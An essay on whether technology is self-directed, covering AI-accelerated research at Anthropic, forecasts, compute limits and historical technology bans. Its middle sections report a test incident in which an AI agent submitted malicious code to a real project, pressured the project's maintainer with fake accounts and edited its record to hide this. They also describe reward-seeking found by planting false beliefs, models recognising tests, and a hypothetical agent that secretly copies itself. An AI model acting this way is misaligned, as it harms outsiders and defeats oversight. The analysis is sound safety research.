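As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Kwa (2026), of METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, argues that coding agents must still have more than doubled researchers' output. The argument assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. Some of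 Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

Staff's own estimates are even higher. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 of Anthropic's research staff was that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would without it. By October, users of its best internal model reported producing about 12 times as much, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

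There is good reason to distrust such answers. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed that the tools had made them faster. METR (2026) has since found signs of a real speed-up, but had trouble measuring it because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. Speed can also increase more than the value of the work. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

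METR came closer to measuring the pace of research itself when it studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. It found that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, a figure METR considered very uncertain.

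If this is right, AI research differs from chip-making, where growth was at best steady even as design software improved. But METR listed several reasons it might have overestimated the change. The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Other causes probably mattered too, especially in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures across the industry, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Human researchers had introduced these models in 2024.

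Outsiders can't check most of METR's evidence, because Anthropic removed the majority of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster too. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought that Anthropic's public report in August had understated the acceleration, although a company about to sell shares might want to exaggerate its progress.

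The benchmark scores make it likely that progress at Anthropic has sped up. The 80 per cent figure is less certain, because it depends on a judgement about how fast the company would have moved without AI.

### Forecasts for 2027

METR's findings had a large effect on the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed the work down. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would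 be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They start from METR's estimates, which they take to mean that AI makes overall progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. This is a bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power. They then extend various trends into the future:

| What the forecasters extend | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
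|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The speed-up from each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

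The dates are close together, but they aren't independent, since most of them rest on figures from Anthropic. Another weakness is that, before METR's findings, even the most aggressive version of the full model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of so large an effect by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues discarded the runs that didn't fit, and say they haven't reached strong conclusions about why the model was wrong. Lifland's own median date moved from about 2030 to 2027.

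In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on these forecasts, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and worries that some people are overreacting. OpenAI's target for an AI researcher that can advance the field is March 2028. A few months of data could easily move all of these dates again.

### Who does the work at each step?

An AI company needs ideas for better models, experiments to test them, computing power to run the experiments, money to pay for the computing power, and goals that determine what counts as better. Machines have taken over some of these much more than others.

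People still choose most of the important ideas, though AI models increasingly suggest them. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the work had turned out, judged the answers. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time. This shows improvement from one model to the next, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than people, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong.

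Machines now do much of the work in experiments. In one Anthropic project, AI agents investigated whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The resulting method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

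*Computing power* depends much more on people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to the final training of its models. AI agents now use chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. AI can help to design chips and use them more efficiently, but people still build the factories, power lines and data centres.

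The *money* comes from investors and from customers who pay to use AI models. The models therefore earn some of it, but most AI companies' spending depends on what investors expect the models to earn later. People can refuse to provide the money or the land. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

People also set the *goals*. They decide what a new model should be able to do, which tests to use and whether to release it. Machines now do some of the judging, as when one Claude model decides whether another has done a task properly. This change would support Smart's view of people as mere catalysts, but so far people have written the judges' instructions and can overrule them. People have a reason to keep checking, because an agent may find a way to raise its score without doing the task.

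The knowledge in AI research is increasingly in code and trained models, which machines can use directly. Machines also try a growing share of the variants, but selection is more divided between machines and people. For example, a program can pick the fastest version of some training code, while people decide whether speed is what they want.

### Could a shortage of computing power slow it down?

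The strongest technical reason to doubt an explosion is that AI researchers can't learn much without experiments, and experiments need chips. A company that suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips would have a long queue of ideas to test. Cunningham and colleagues give a simple example in which training depends on two processes whose costs add together. If the costs are equal and AI can improve only one process, the total cost can fall by at most half, even if AI makes that process free. Progress would speed up for a while and then return to its old pace.

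Better software may also depend on bigger machines. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme case, a company would need more chips to get any benefit from its newest algorithms. But they note that researchers may have developed algorithms for large machines because the machines kept growing. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that don't need additional chips.

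Eth and Davidson discuss two obstacles, the computing that experiments require and the months it takes to train a model from scratch, and think both have workarounds. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing needed for experiments and training, so a fixed set of chips can do more of both each year. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has fallen by a factor of about 700. A company can also improve an existing model instead of starting again.

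This reply shows that the shortage needn't stop progress, but it doesn't show how much progress is possible on the same chips. Experiments on small models need the least computing power, but the most useful experiments may need models nearly as large as the one a company plans to release. Estimates of how well extra research labour can make up for missing computing power have been inconclusive. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop faster progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times about particular bottlenecks and wasn't confident in its answer.

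A company can also buy more chips. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which helps to produce better models. This second loop could keep progress accelerating even if software improvements alone could not. But it is limited by the speed of construction, and it depends on every mine, factory and power station that supplies a data centre. If the people in those places stopped work, the AI systems doing research could keep improving their software only until the power failed or too many of their chips wore out.

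## AI agents that act on aims nobody gave them

In AI research, people still set the goals, even where machines do most of the work. Technology would be autonomous in the third sense, self-directed, only if it pursued goals nobody had given it. The obvious candidates are AI agents that have done things their operators neither asked for nor wanted. By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had all disclosed such cases, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

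Disobedience is weak evidence that an agent has its own aims, though. Suppose a company tells a courier to deliver a parcel by noon, and the courier runs three red lights to do it. The company would probably object, but the courier was still pursuing the company's goal. A courier who borrows the van at night to run a furniture business is pursuing a separate goal.

### A security test that reached real people

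In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave seven models a hacking challenge in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these runs to its own model, Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total. The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had no incidents in their combined 44 runs.

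In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real, publicly used software project. It then created fake accounts and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

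The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and the public can't use the models in that configuration. Nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone, because AISI hadn't thought that necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits. But the mistake can't fully explain the behavior, since the agent sometimes acted this way even when it had the instructions it needed.

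AISI concluded that Mythos 5 did all this to complete the task it was given. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and AISI regards the deception as a by-product of its persistence.

### What happened in the replays

AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations in October, and both replayed parts of the incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic started replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of them, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. So the attack was repeatable, and the situation alone doesn't explain it.

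In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI tested whether Mythos 5 had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. They restarted it from just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information to its summary of the work so far, indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the agent was on the real internet. Even with all 16, it attacked in every replay. But when the researchers stopped it and asked it directly, about four pieces were enough for it to say, more often than not, that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. Six of the seven models they tested this way often attacked despite saying that it would harm real people.

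When the summary also contained a section that said not to attack, Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 replays. Järviniemi and colleagues rightly find those three worrying, but the other 22 are evidence about whose goal it was pursuing. Facts about harm hardly affected Mythos 5, while an instruction usually stopped it, as we would expect from a system that pursues an assigned task with too little regard for anything else. If it had wanted to attack the project for reasons unconnected with the task, the instruction should have made less difference.

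Mythos 5 also made bad arguments for carrying on. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent too because the project contained a file written for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers use. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they admit that this is difficult to establish.

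Anthropic judged the conduct severely dishonest. In a statement quoted by The Indian Express, the company says its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but that the underlying failures are not necessarily limited to hacking. Such failures may not be common, though. Anthropic had already investigated four other incidents, in which its models were told they were in a simulation but had internet access by mistake. When it searched past records, including 9.2 million transcripts reviewed by Claude, it found no other cases as serious as those four.

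### Did the newer models improve?

If the attack was a fault, better training should be able to reduce it. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 new hacking challenges, simulating everything this time so that the agents couldn't harm anyone. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and looked at the reasons it gave when it held back:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
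|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

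GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, mainly because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same priorities might attempt one. The low figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of its runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2 per cent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. AISI's researchers say they can't confidently credit the training. If the newer models behaved well because they suspected a test, they may not behave as well when they don't suspect one.

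### An aim that came from training

AISI suspects that training which favours completing tasks caused Mythos 5's bias, but it doesn't know enough about that training to confirm this. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models, could study OpenAI's o3 more closely because they had versions of it from different stages of one training run.

Much of this kind of training relies on an automated grader, which scores a model's answers so that training can reinforce the ones that score well. The company may want the model to learn to write good code, for example, but the model may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is difficult to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend, as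 long as the grader rewards the right things.

The researchers therefore gave the model false beliefs about what the grader rewarded. They trained two copies of it, each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a coding task.

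| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of what the grader supposedly wanted grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A model that followed OpenAI's leadership would have done the opposite, breaking the promise more often when it believed the grader wanted honesty and the leadership wanted the task done.

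The team found a similar trend in 14 coding tests in which the grader and another authority supposedly disagreed about harmless matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. To check the method, the researchers trained models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it correctly identified which one each model had been trained to please.

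These versions of o3 had no safety training, and the results cover only coding tasks, so they don't show how the finished product behaves. But the results are better evidence of an aim nobody chose than the AISI incident. OpenAI built the grader to produce useful behaviour and didn't choose to make meeting its criteria a goal in itself. The tendency probably grew because guessing what a grader will reward raises scores on many different tasks.

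The aim may still depend on people. A pure reward-seeker has nothing to seek when there is no grader and it doesn't imagine one. Højmark and colleagues also describe a model that satisfies its grader to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding changes to itself or gaining influence later. Such a model would be much closer to self-direction. Their test can't distinguish the two types, since both follow the grader while it is observing them.

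### Agents that reused one another's work

An unwanted aim would matter more for the larger claim if it could pass from machine to machine. During the July test, agents passed on some know-how, but not a new aim. One agent left messages on a public website offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and materials it had left behind. AISI says that later agents found and used them. No person had passed the knowledge along, but AISI and the website's owner stopped this by removing the material.

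The later agents were working on the same challenge, so the abandoned accounts and instructions they reused served a goal that AISI had set. This material also gave the agents only a memory, which is one part of what a learning system needs. To learn as a population, they would also have had to keep the methods that worked and drop the ones that failed, and a few cases of reuse can't show that they did.

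### Faults, or the first signs of self-direction?

This evidence can be read as a sign that self-directed technology has begun to appear. People who hold this view can argue that nobody chose the priorities these models acted on. They can also argue that an aim produced by training can still be a system's own, since people get many of their aims from genes and upbringing. The o3 results give this view some support.

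These cases can also be read as faults in how systems pursue goals that people set, and people can switch those systems off. The July incident fits this reading well. AISI traces the agent's actions to the challenge, and an instruction usually stopped the attack in the replays. For full autonomy, Wheeler requires a plan of life that the agent formed for itself, and nothing about the incident resembles one.

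People can switch off an AI agent that acts without authorisation, but only if they notice what it is doing. AISI ended every run within an hour of raising the alarm, but the agents had been taking unauthorised actions since 25 July, three days earlier. An off switch also affects how much a system can do, not whether it has goals. A patient on a ventilator still has goals, even though someone else could turn the machine off.

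If an agent is only pursuing its task badly, its misconduct should vary with the task and stop when the task ends or is cancelled, whereas a self-directed agent should keep returning to the same aim. Suppose a model writes tax software, plans a conference and checks a proof, and during each task secretly uses some of its computing time to keep a copy of itself running elsewhere. If it does this even though doing so lowers its scores and its operators have forbidden it, neither the tasks nor the grader can explain the behaviour. Researchers could also adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues by changing what a model believes about its grader and its developers. If the model kept pursuing the same aim through every such change, that aim would be a good candidate for one of its own.

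Anthropic (2026) describes a case that shows why the aim has to persist. A maintainer of matplotlib, a software library, rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a hostile article about him. Anthropic describes the article as an attempt to make him reverse the decision, so it still served the job of getting the code accepted. It would look more like a grudge if the agent had kept attacking him after the code was accepted or the job was cancelled.

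Such observations are getting harder to make, because models increasingly recognise tests. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model gave an answer that looked loyal to users, but said it should side with them because graders would reward that. Researchers may therefore have to look inside the models as well. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that it was taking a grader into account in about 5 per cent of the sampled episodes, even where neither the instructions nor the model mentioned grading.

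## Technologies that were stopped, delayed or steered

An AI agent with lasting aims of its own would make at least one part of technology self-directed. But technology could be uncontrolled even without such an agent. If it is, most attempts to stop a technology should fail, which can be checked against centuries of past attempts.

*Technological determinism* is the view that technology follows a largely fixed course and shapes society more than society shapes it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, defend a strong version. They argue that humanity will develop much the same technologies in much the same order whatever anyone decides, just as a stream running into a valley will reach the valley floor despite barriers in its way. They apply this to AI companies' choice between building tools that help workers and building agents that replace them.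 They think the agents will be so much more useful that somebody will build them, so a company can only choose whether to build them first.

All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. They therefore have a business reason to want readers to agree, though their argument could still be right.

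### Two inventors at once

Their first evidence is that separate inventors often produce the same thing at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of making aluminium. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in April. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for nearly identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton thought this was the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

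Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model of 2023, first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model about two years later, in 2022.

These cases are good evidence that individual inventors matter less than we tend to think. If Bell had never worked on the telephone, people would still have had telephones before long. But a rule that applies to all inventors can have a much larger effect than a decision by one of them. Suppose ten teams are working on an invention, and each has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding within a decade. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97 per cent. If one team gives up on principle, the chance is still 96 per cent. If a rule cuts every team's chance to 3 per cent, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 26 per cent.

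Simultaneous invention is a reason to expect little from a lone boycott, but it is much weaker evidence that a whole society, or several societies together, could not refuse a technology. The examples also come from a list of things people did invent, which leaves out any invention that everybody passed over.

Barnett and colleagues' other argument from history is that separate civilisations end up with similar technologies, from which they infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They list the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations made independently. When the Spanish under Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the two populations had been apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, hereditary nobles and tax collectors.

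Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, points out that the wheel is an awkward example. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. The Maya even had raised, paved roads on which they could have used carts, including one more than sixty miles long.

Some historians explain the absence of carts by the lack of animals that could pull them. Drago doubts this, because people can push a barrow themselves and because the Incas had llamas but used them to carry packs. Steep ground may have made carts less useful than he assumes. But the Mesoamericans had the wheel and roads and never combined them, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed sequence. The list of similarities is also selective, since it leaves out the steel, guns and ocean-going ships that Spain had and the Aztecs lacked.

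### Bans that failed

Barnett and colleagues also cite attempts to hold technology back. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, but Protestantism spread anyway. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the American government classed strong encryption as a munition, but gave up within about five years as the software spread over the internet.

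Kelly had already made a longer list for *The Futility of Prohibition*. He looked for every case in the past 1,000 years in which a nation, religious group or culture had officially banned a technology on a large scale, and found about 40. He concluded that bans only postpone a technology and have been getting shorter.

His selection of bans undermines both conclusions. The chart includes only bans that had already ended, so they all look temporary. A ban that began in 1500 could last three centuries and still appear, but one that began in 1990 had to end quickly. Recent bans would therefore look short even if bans were lasting as long as ever.

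Some bans and secrets also lasted a long time despite large rewards for breaking them. China kept silk-making from spreading west for several centuries, although foreign buyers paid heavily for the cloth.

Barnett and colleagues respond to exceptions by narrowing their claim to technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Drago objects that this makes the claim unfalsifiable, because a technology's importance is then judged by whether people developed it. He is right that they offer no way to measure the advantage in advance. But someone could test the claim by ranking technologies by their expected benefits and checking whether bans on the most useful ones fail most often, and there is a plausible reason to expect that they do.

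### How competition can make choices look like fate

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, set out that reason in 2015. He was trying to settle a dispute among people who study technology. Those who look closely at a single invention, such as the bicycle, find people arguing over what it should be and choosing among several versions. Those who look at whole centuries find trends that nobody seems to control. Dafoe thinks both groups are right about the scale they study, and links the two scales roughly like this:

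1. A new technology appears, and each group of people can adopt it or ignore it.
2. One group adopts it and becomes richer or better armed.
3. That group competes with its neighbours for trade, land or security.
4. The neighbours adopt the technology too, or they lose resources and perhaps their independence.

People choose at every step, but competition weeds out the groups that choose differently, so from a distance the technology seems to have been directing them. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe, then director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, accepted the old saying that technology merely opens a door. He added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

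Wars are fairly rare, so much of this pressure comes from anticipating them. A government imagines losing a war and buys the new weapon before anyone attacks. Dafoe compares this to engineers who test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for a crash. A wind tunnel is only useful if it resembles real flight conditions, and a government that exaggerates the threat may likewise rush into a technology it could safely have refused. Dafoe acknowledges that critics could blame such a decision on ideology instead of competition, and it is often hard to tell which was responsible.

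His mechanism is a partial answer to the objection that technology can't evolve by selection because there is only one technium. There have been many societies, and competition among them can preserve some technologies and eliminate others. But competition selects a society together with its tools, so this again supports only the version of the claim that counts people as part of technology.

The speed at which an advantage builds up also matters. Suppose a country that adopts some technology grows by 2 per cent a year, while a neighbour that refuses it grows by 1 per cent. After ten years, the first country has gained only 10 per cent relative to its neighbour, a gap the neighbour might hardly notice. After a century, it has gained by a factor of 2.7. If the first country grew by 11 per cent a year instead, it would gain by a factor of about 2.6 in a single decade.

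Restraint should therefore last longest when a technology's advantage is small or slow to arrive, when people have a good substitute, or when they have few dangerous rivals. It should also last if the rivals agree to hold back together and can check that everyone does. This theory is more useful than the image of the stream in the valley because it helps us work out where to look for failures.

### Cloning and nuclear power

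Scientists near Edinburgh produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. She was the only live birth from 277 cloned eggs. Britain banned the cloning of human babies in 2001, and dozens of other countries have similar laws. The United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005. In 2018, Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned monkeys by much the same method, yet thirty years after Dolly no human clone has been confirmed.

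Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a genuine counterexample. They give it little weight because a cloned child takes decades to grow up, so a country would wait a long time for any advantage. That fits Dafoe's mechanism well. Cloning is also a poor test of whether laws can hold back something many people want, because few people have wanted to clone themselves, couples who can't conceive usually have other options, and the method fails far too often to be safe.

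Nuclear power is more revealing because so many people did want it. France began a huge building programme in 1974 and now gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990. Germany closed its last three in April 2023. France borders both countries and has similar incomes, and reactors work the same way in all three, yet it made the opposite choice.

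Barnett and colleagues reply that a technology is easy to restrain when a substitute works nearly as well for about the same price. Germany, for example, could burn coal and gas. This explanation is reasonable, but many technologies have substitutes, so the exception to their rule is wide.

Economics, as well as politics, held back nuclear power in the United States. Power companies were cancelling orders for reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, because costs were rising and demand was growing more slowly than they had expected. The American regulator approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012. Restraint can be reversed when the rewards change. In September 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from a mothballed reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner planned to restart, to match the power its data centres use.

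Drago instead uses the example of energy to argue that people can deliberately create a substitute. Solar and wind power once cost far more than coal. Governments subsidised them anyway, largely because of climate change, and they now compete on price. The subsidies deserve more of the credit if costs fall as cumulative production grows (Wright's law) than if they fall with time regardless.

Researchers call this kind of steering *differential technological development*. It means speeding up safer or protective technologies so they arrive before the dangerous ones, or soon after. Dafoe's example is the seat belt, which someone could have invented before the car. He thinks the idea is important but doubts it is often practical. To use it, people have to find two workable paths and predict the consequences of each. Solar power was an unusually easy case, because scientists already knew what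 was wrong with coal and how a solar panel worked.

### Nuclear weapons

Barnett and colleagues consider a technology with no substitute to be the true test, and they choose the atomic bomb. The early history supports them. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945, followed by the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. An American proposal in 1946 to put atomic energy under international control failed. Dafoe's mechanism predicts this outcome when the advantage is enormous and the rivals distrust each other.

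The later history of nuclear weapons gives much less support to the idea that technology is beyond human control. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and today only nine countries have nuclear weapons. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them around 1990. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, and no country has used one in war since August 1945.

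Several things made this possible. Enriched uranium is hard to produce, especially in secret. The United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, which reduced their need for their own bombs. Luck also helped. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false, and didn't report it as an attack.

People failed to prevent nuclear weapons, but they have had a good deal of control over who owns them, how many exist and whether anyone uses them. Barnett and colleagues claimed only that nobody could forgo such a powerful technology entirely, but the difference between nine nuclear powers and 25 matters a great deal to most people.

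### Did Japan give up the gun?

In The Technium, Kelly lists four exceptions to his rule that societies keep technologies that work. Three are losses of knowledge, including the recipe for Greek fire, a Byzantine weapon that burned on water. In the fourth, Japan supposedly gave up a technology on purpose.

As Kelly tells it, Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within decades guns were deciding battles. The ruling warriors came to see them as vulgar, centralised their production and banished them by 1668. The Japanese went back to swords until Commodore Perry of the United States Navy forced them to bring back guns in 1879.

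Kelly's story is wrong as a whole, and it also has errors in its details. Perry arrived in 1853, and by 1879 he had been dead for 21 years. Kelly also says here that the ban lasted two centuries, but in *The Futility of Prohibition* he says it lasted one.

Its main source in English is a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, explains that Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's account because the archives contradict it. Regional lords kept records of the guns that villagers owned:

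| Place | Year | Guns owned by villagers |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the Kumamoto domain | 1634 | 1,630 |
| Parts of the Kumamoto domain | 1641 | 2,173 |
| Matsumoto domain | 1687 | More than 1,000 |
| Villages on Shiiba mountain | 1745 | 436 |
| Villages on Shiiba mountain | 1836 | 586 |
| Mibu domain | 1863 | 158 |

The Shiiba villages had 955 households in 1745, so there was nearly one gun for every two households. In Matsumoto, the warriors had 200 guns, far fewer than the villagers had. Villagers used their guns to hunt, and to kill or scare off the boar and deer that ate their crops.

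In 1588, a Japanese decree ordered villagers to hand over their weapons, including guns. In practice, officials cared mostly about who could carry swords in public, which marked a person's class. After a large revolt in 1637 and 1638, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor returned them in 1639. According to Enomoto, Japan's strict gun laws grew out of the Allied occupation after 1945, when the American-led authorities wanted to disarm a defeated population.

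Japan kept its guns but steered the technology by restraining their use. Villages registered guns and decided who could be trusted with one. Lords and villagers had an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other, and villagers who took guns to a protest fired them only as signals. The central government also restricted gunsmiths, who made fewer guns as the country stayed at peace.

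Dafoe also relies on Japan, and repeated to 80,000 Hours the claim that the country had "uninvented" firearms. Although that claim needs correcting, his mechanism still holds. Japan had no major war for two centuries after the revolt, and the sea made it hard to invade, so it had little pressure to develop better weapons. Then Perry arrived with steamships and powerful cannon, and promised to return with more ships. Within 15 years a new government was in power, and it set out to import Western industry as fast as it could. Japan's history therefore doesn't show whether a society could renounce a useful weapon while its rivals kept it.

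### Can people get better at saying no?

Soon after the Mechanize essay came out, Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that past failures may be a poor guide if people are learning to coordinate. He agrees that humanity doesn't currently act as one well-coordinated agent. But he thinks it could become better coordinated, and that a civilisation able to act deliberately could choose its route through the possible technologies.

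The history of restraint offers some support for this. No sixteenth-century king could have sent inspectors into a rival's gun foundries, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites around the world. Governments also cooperated to phase out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, although substitutes made that easier. Still, better coordination is only a possibility. Kulveit himself describes a race between people who are building tools for coordination and people who are making human labour worthless.

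Even if technology's destination were fixed, people could still influence when and how it got there. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply from a self-described technological determinist, notes that plenty of water sits in lakes and glaciers high above the sea, some of it frozen for a million years. It also compares how Canada and India left the British Empire. Both were going to become independent eventually, but Canada did so slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

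Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology. They also assume this when they appeal to engineers. Drago thinks that anyone who believed full automation was inevitable wouldn't need to recruit people to bring it about. Barnett and colleagues could answer that recruits will bring it about sooner. But if joining the work can speed it up, rules, strikes or a shortage of recruits can slow it down, and most people who want to restrain AI are asking for more time.

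### Attempts to slow AI in 2026

Some of the requests come from inside the industry. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The request suggests they don't think anyone has good tools for this yet. The letter fits Dafoe's account of competition, since people at many rival companies were appealing to a government that could set rules for all of them.

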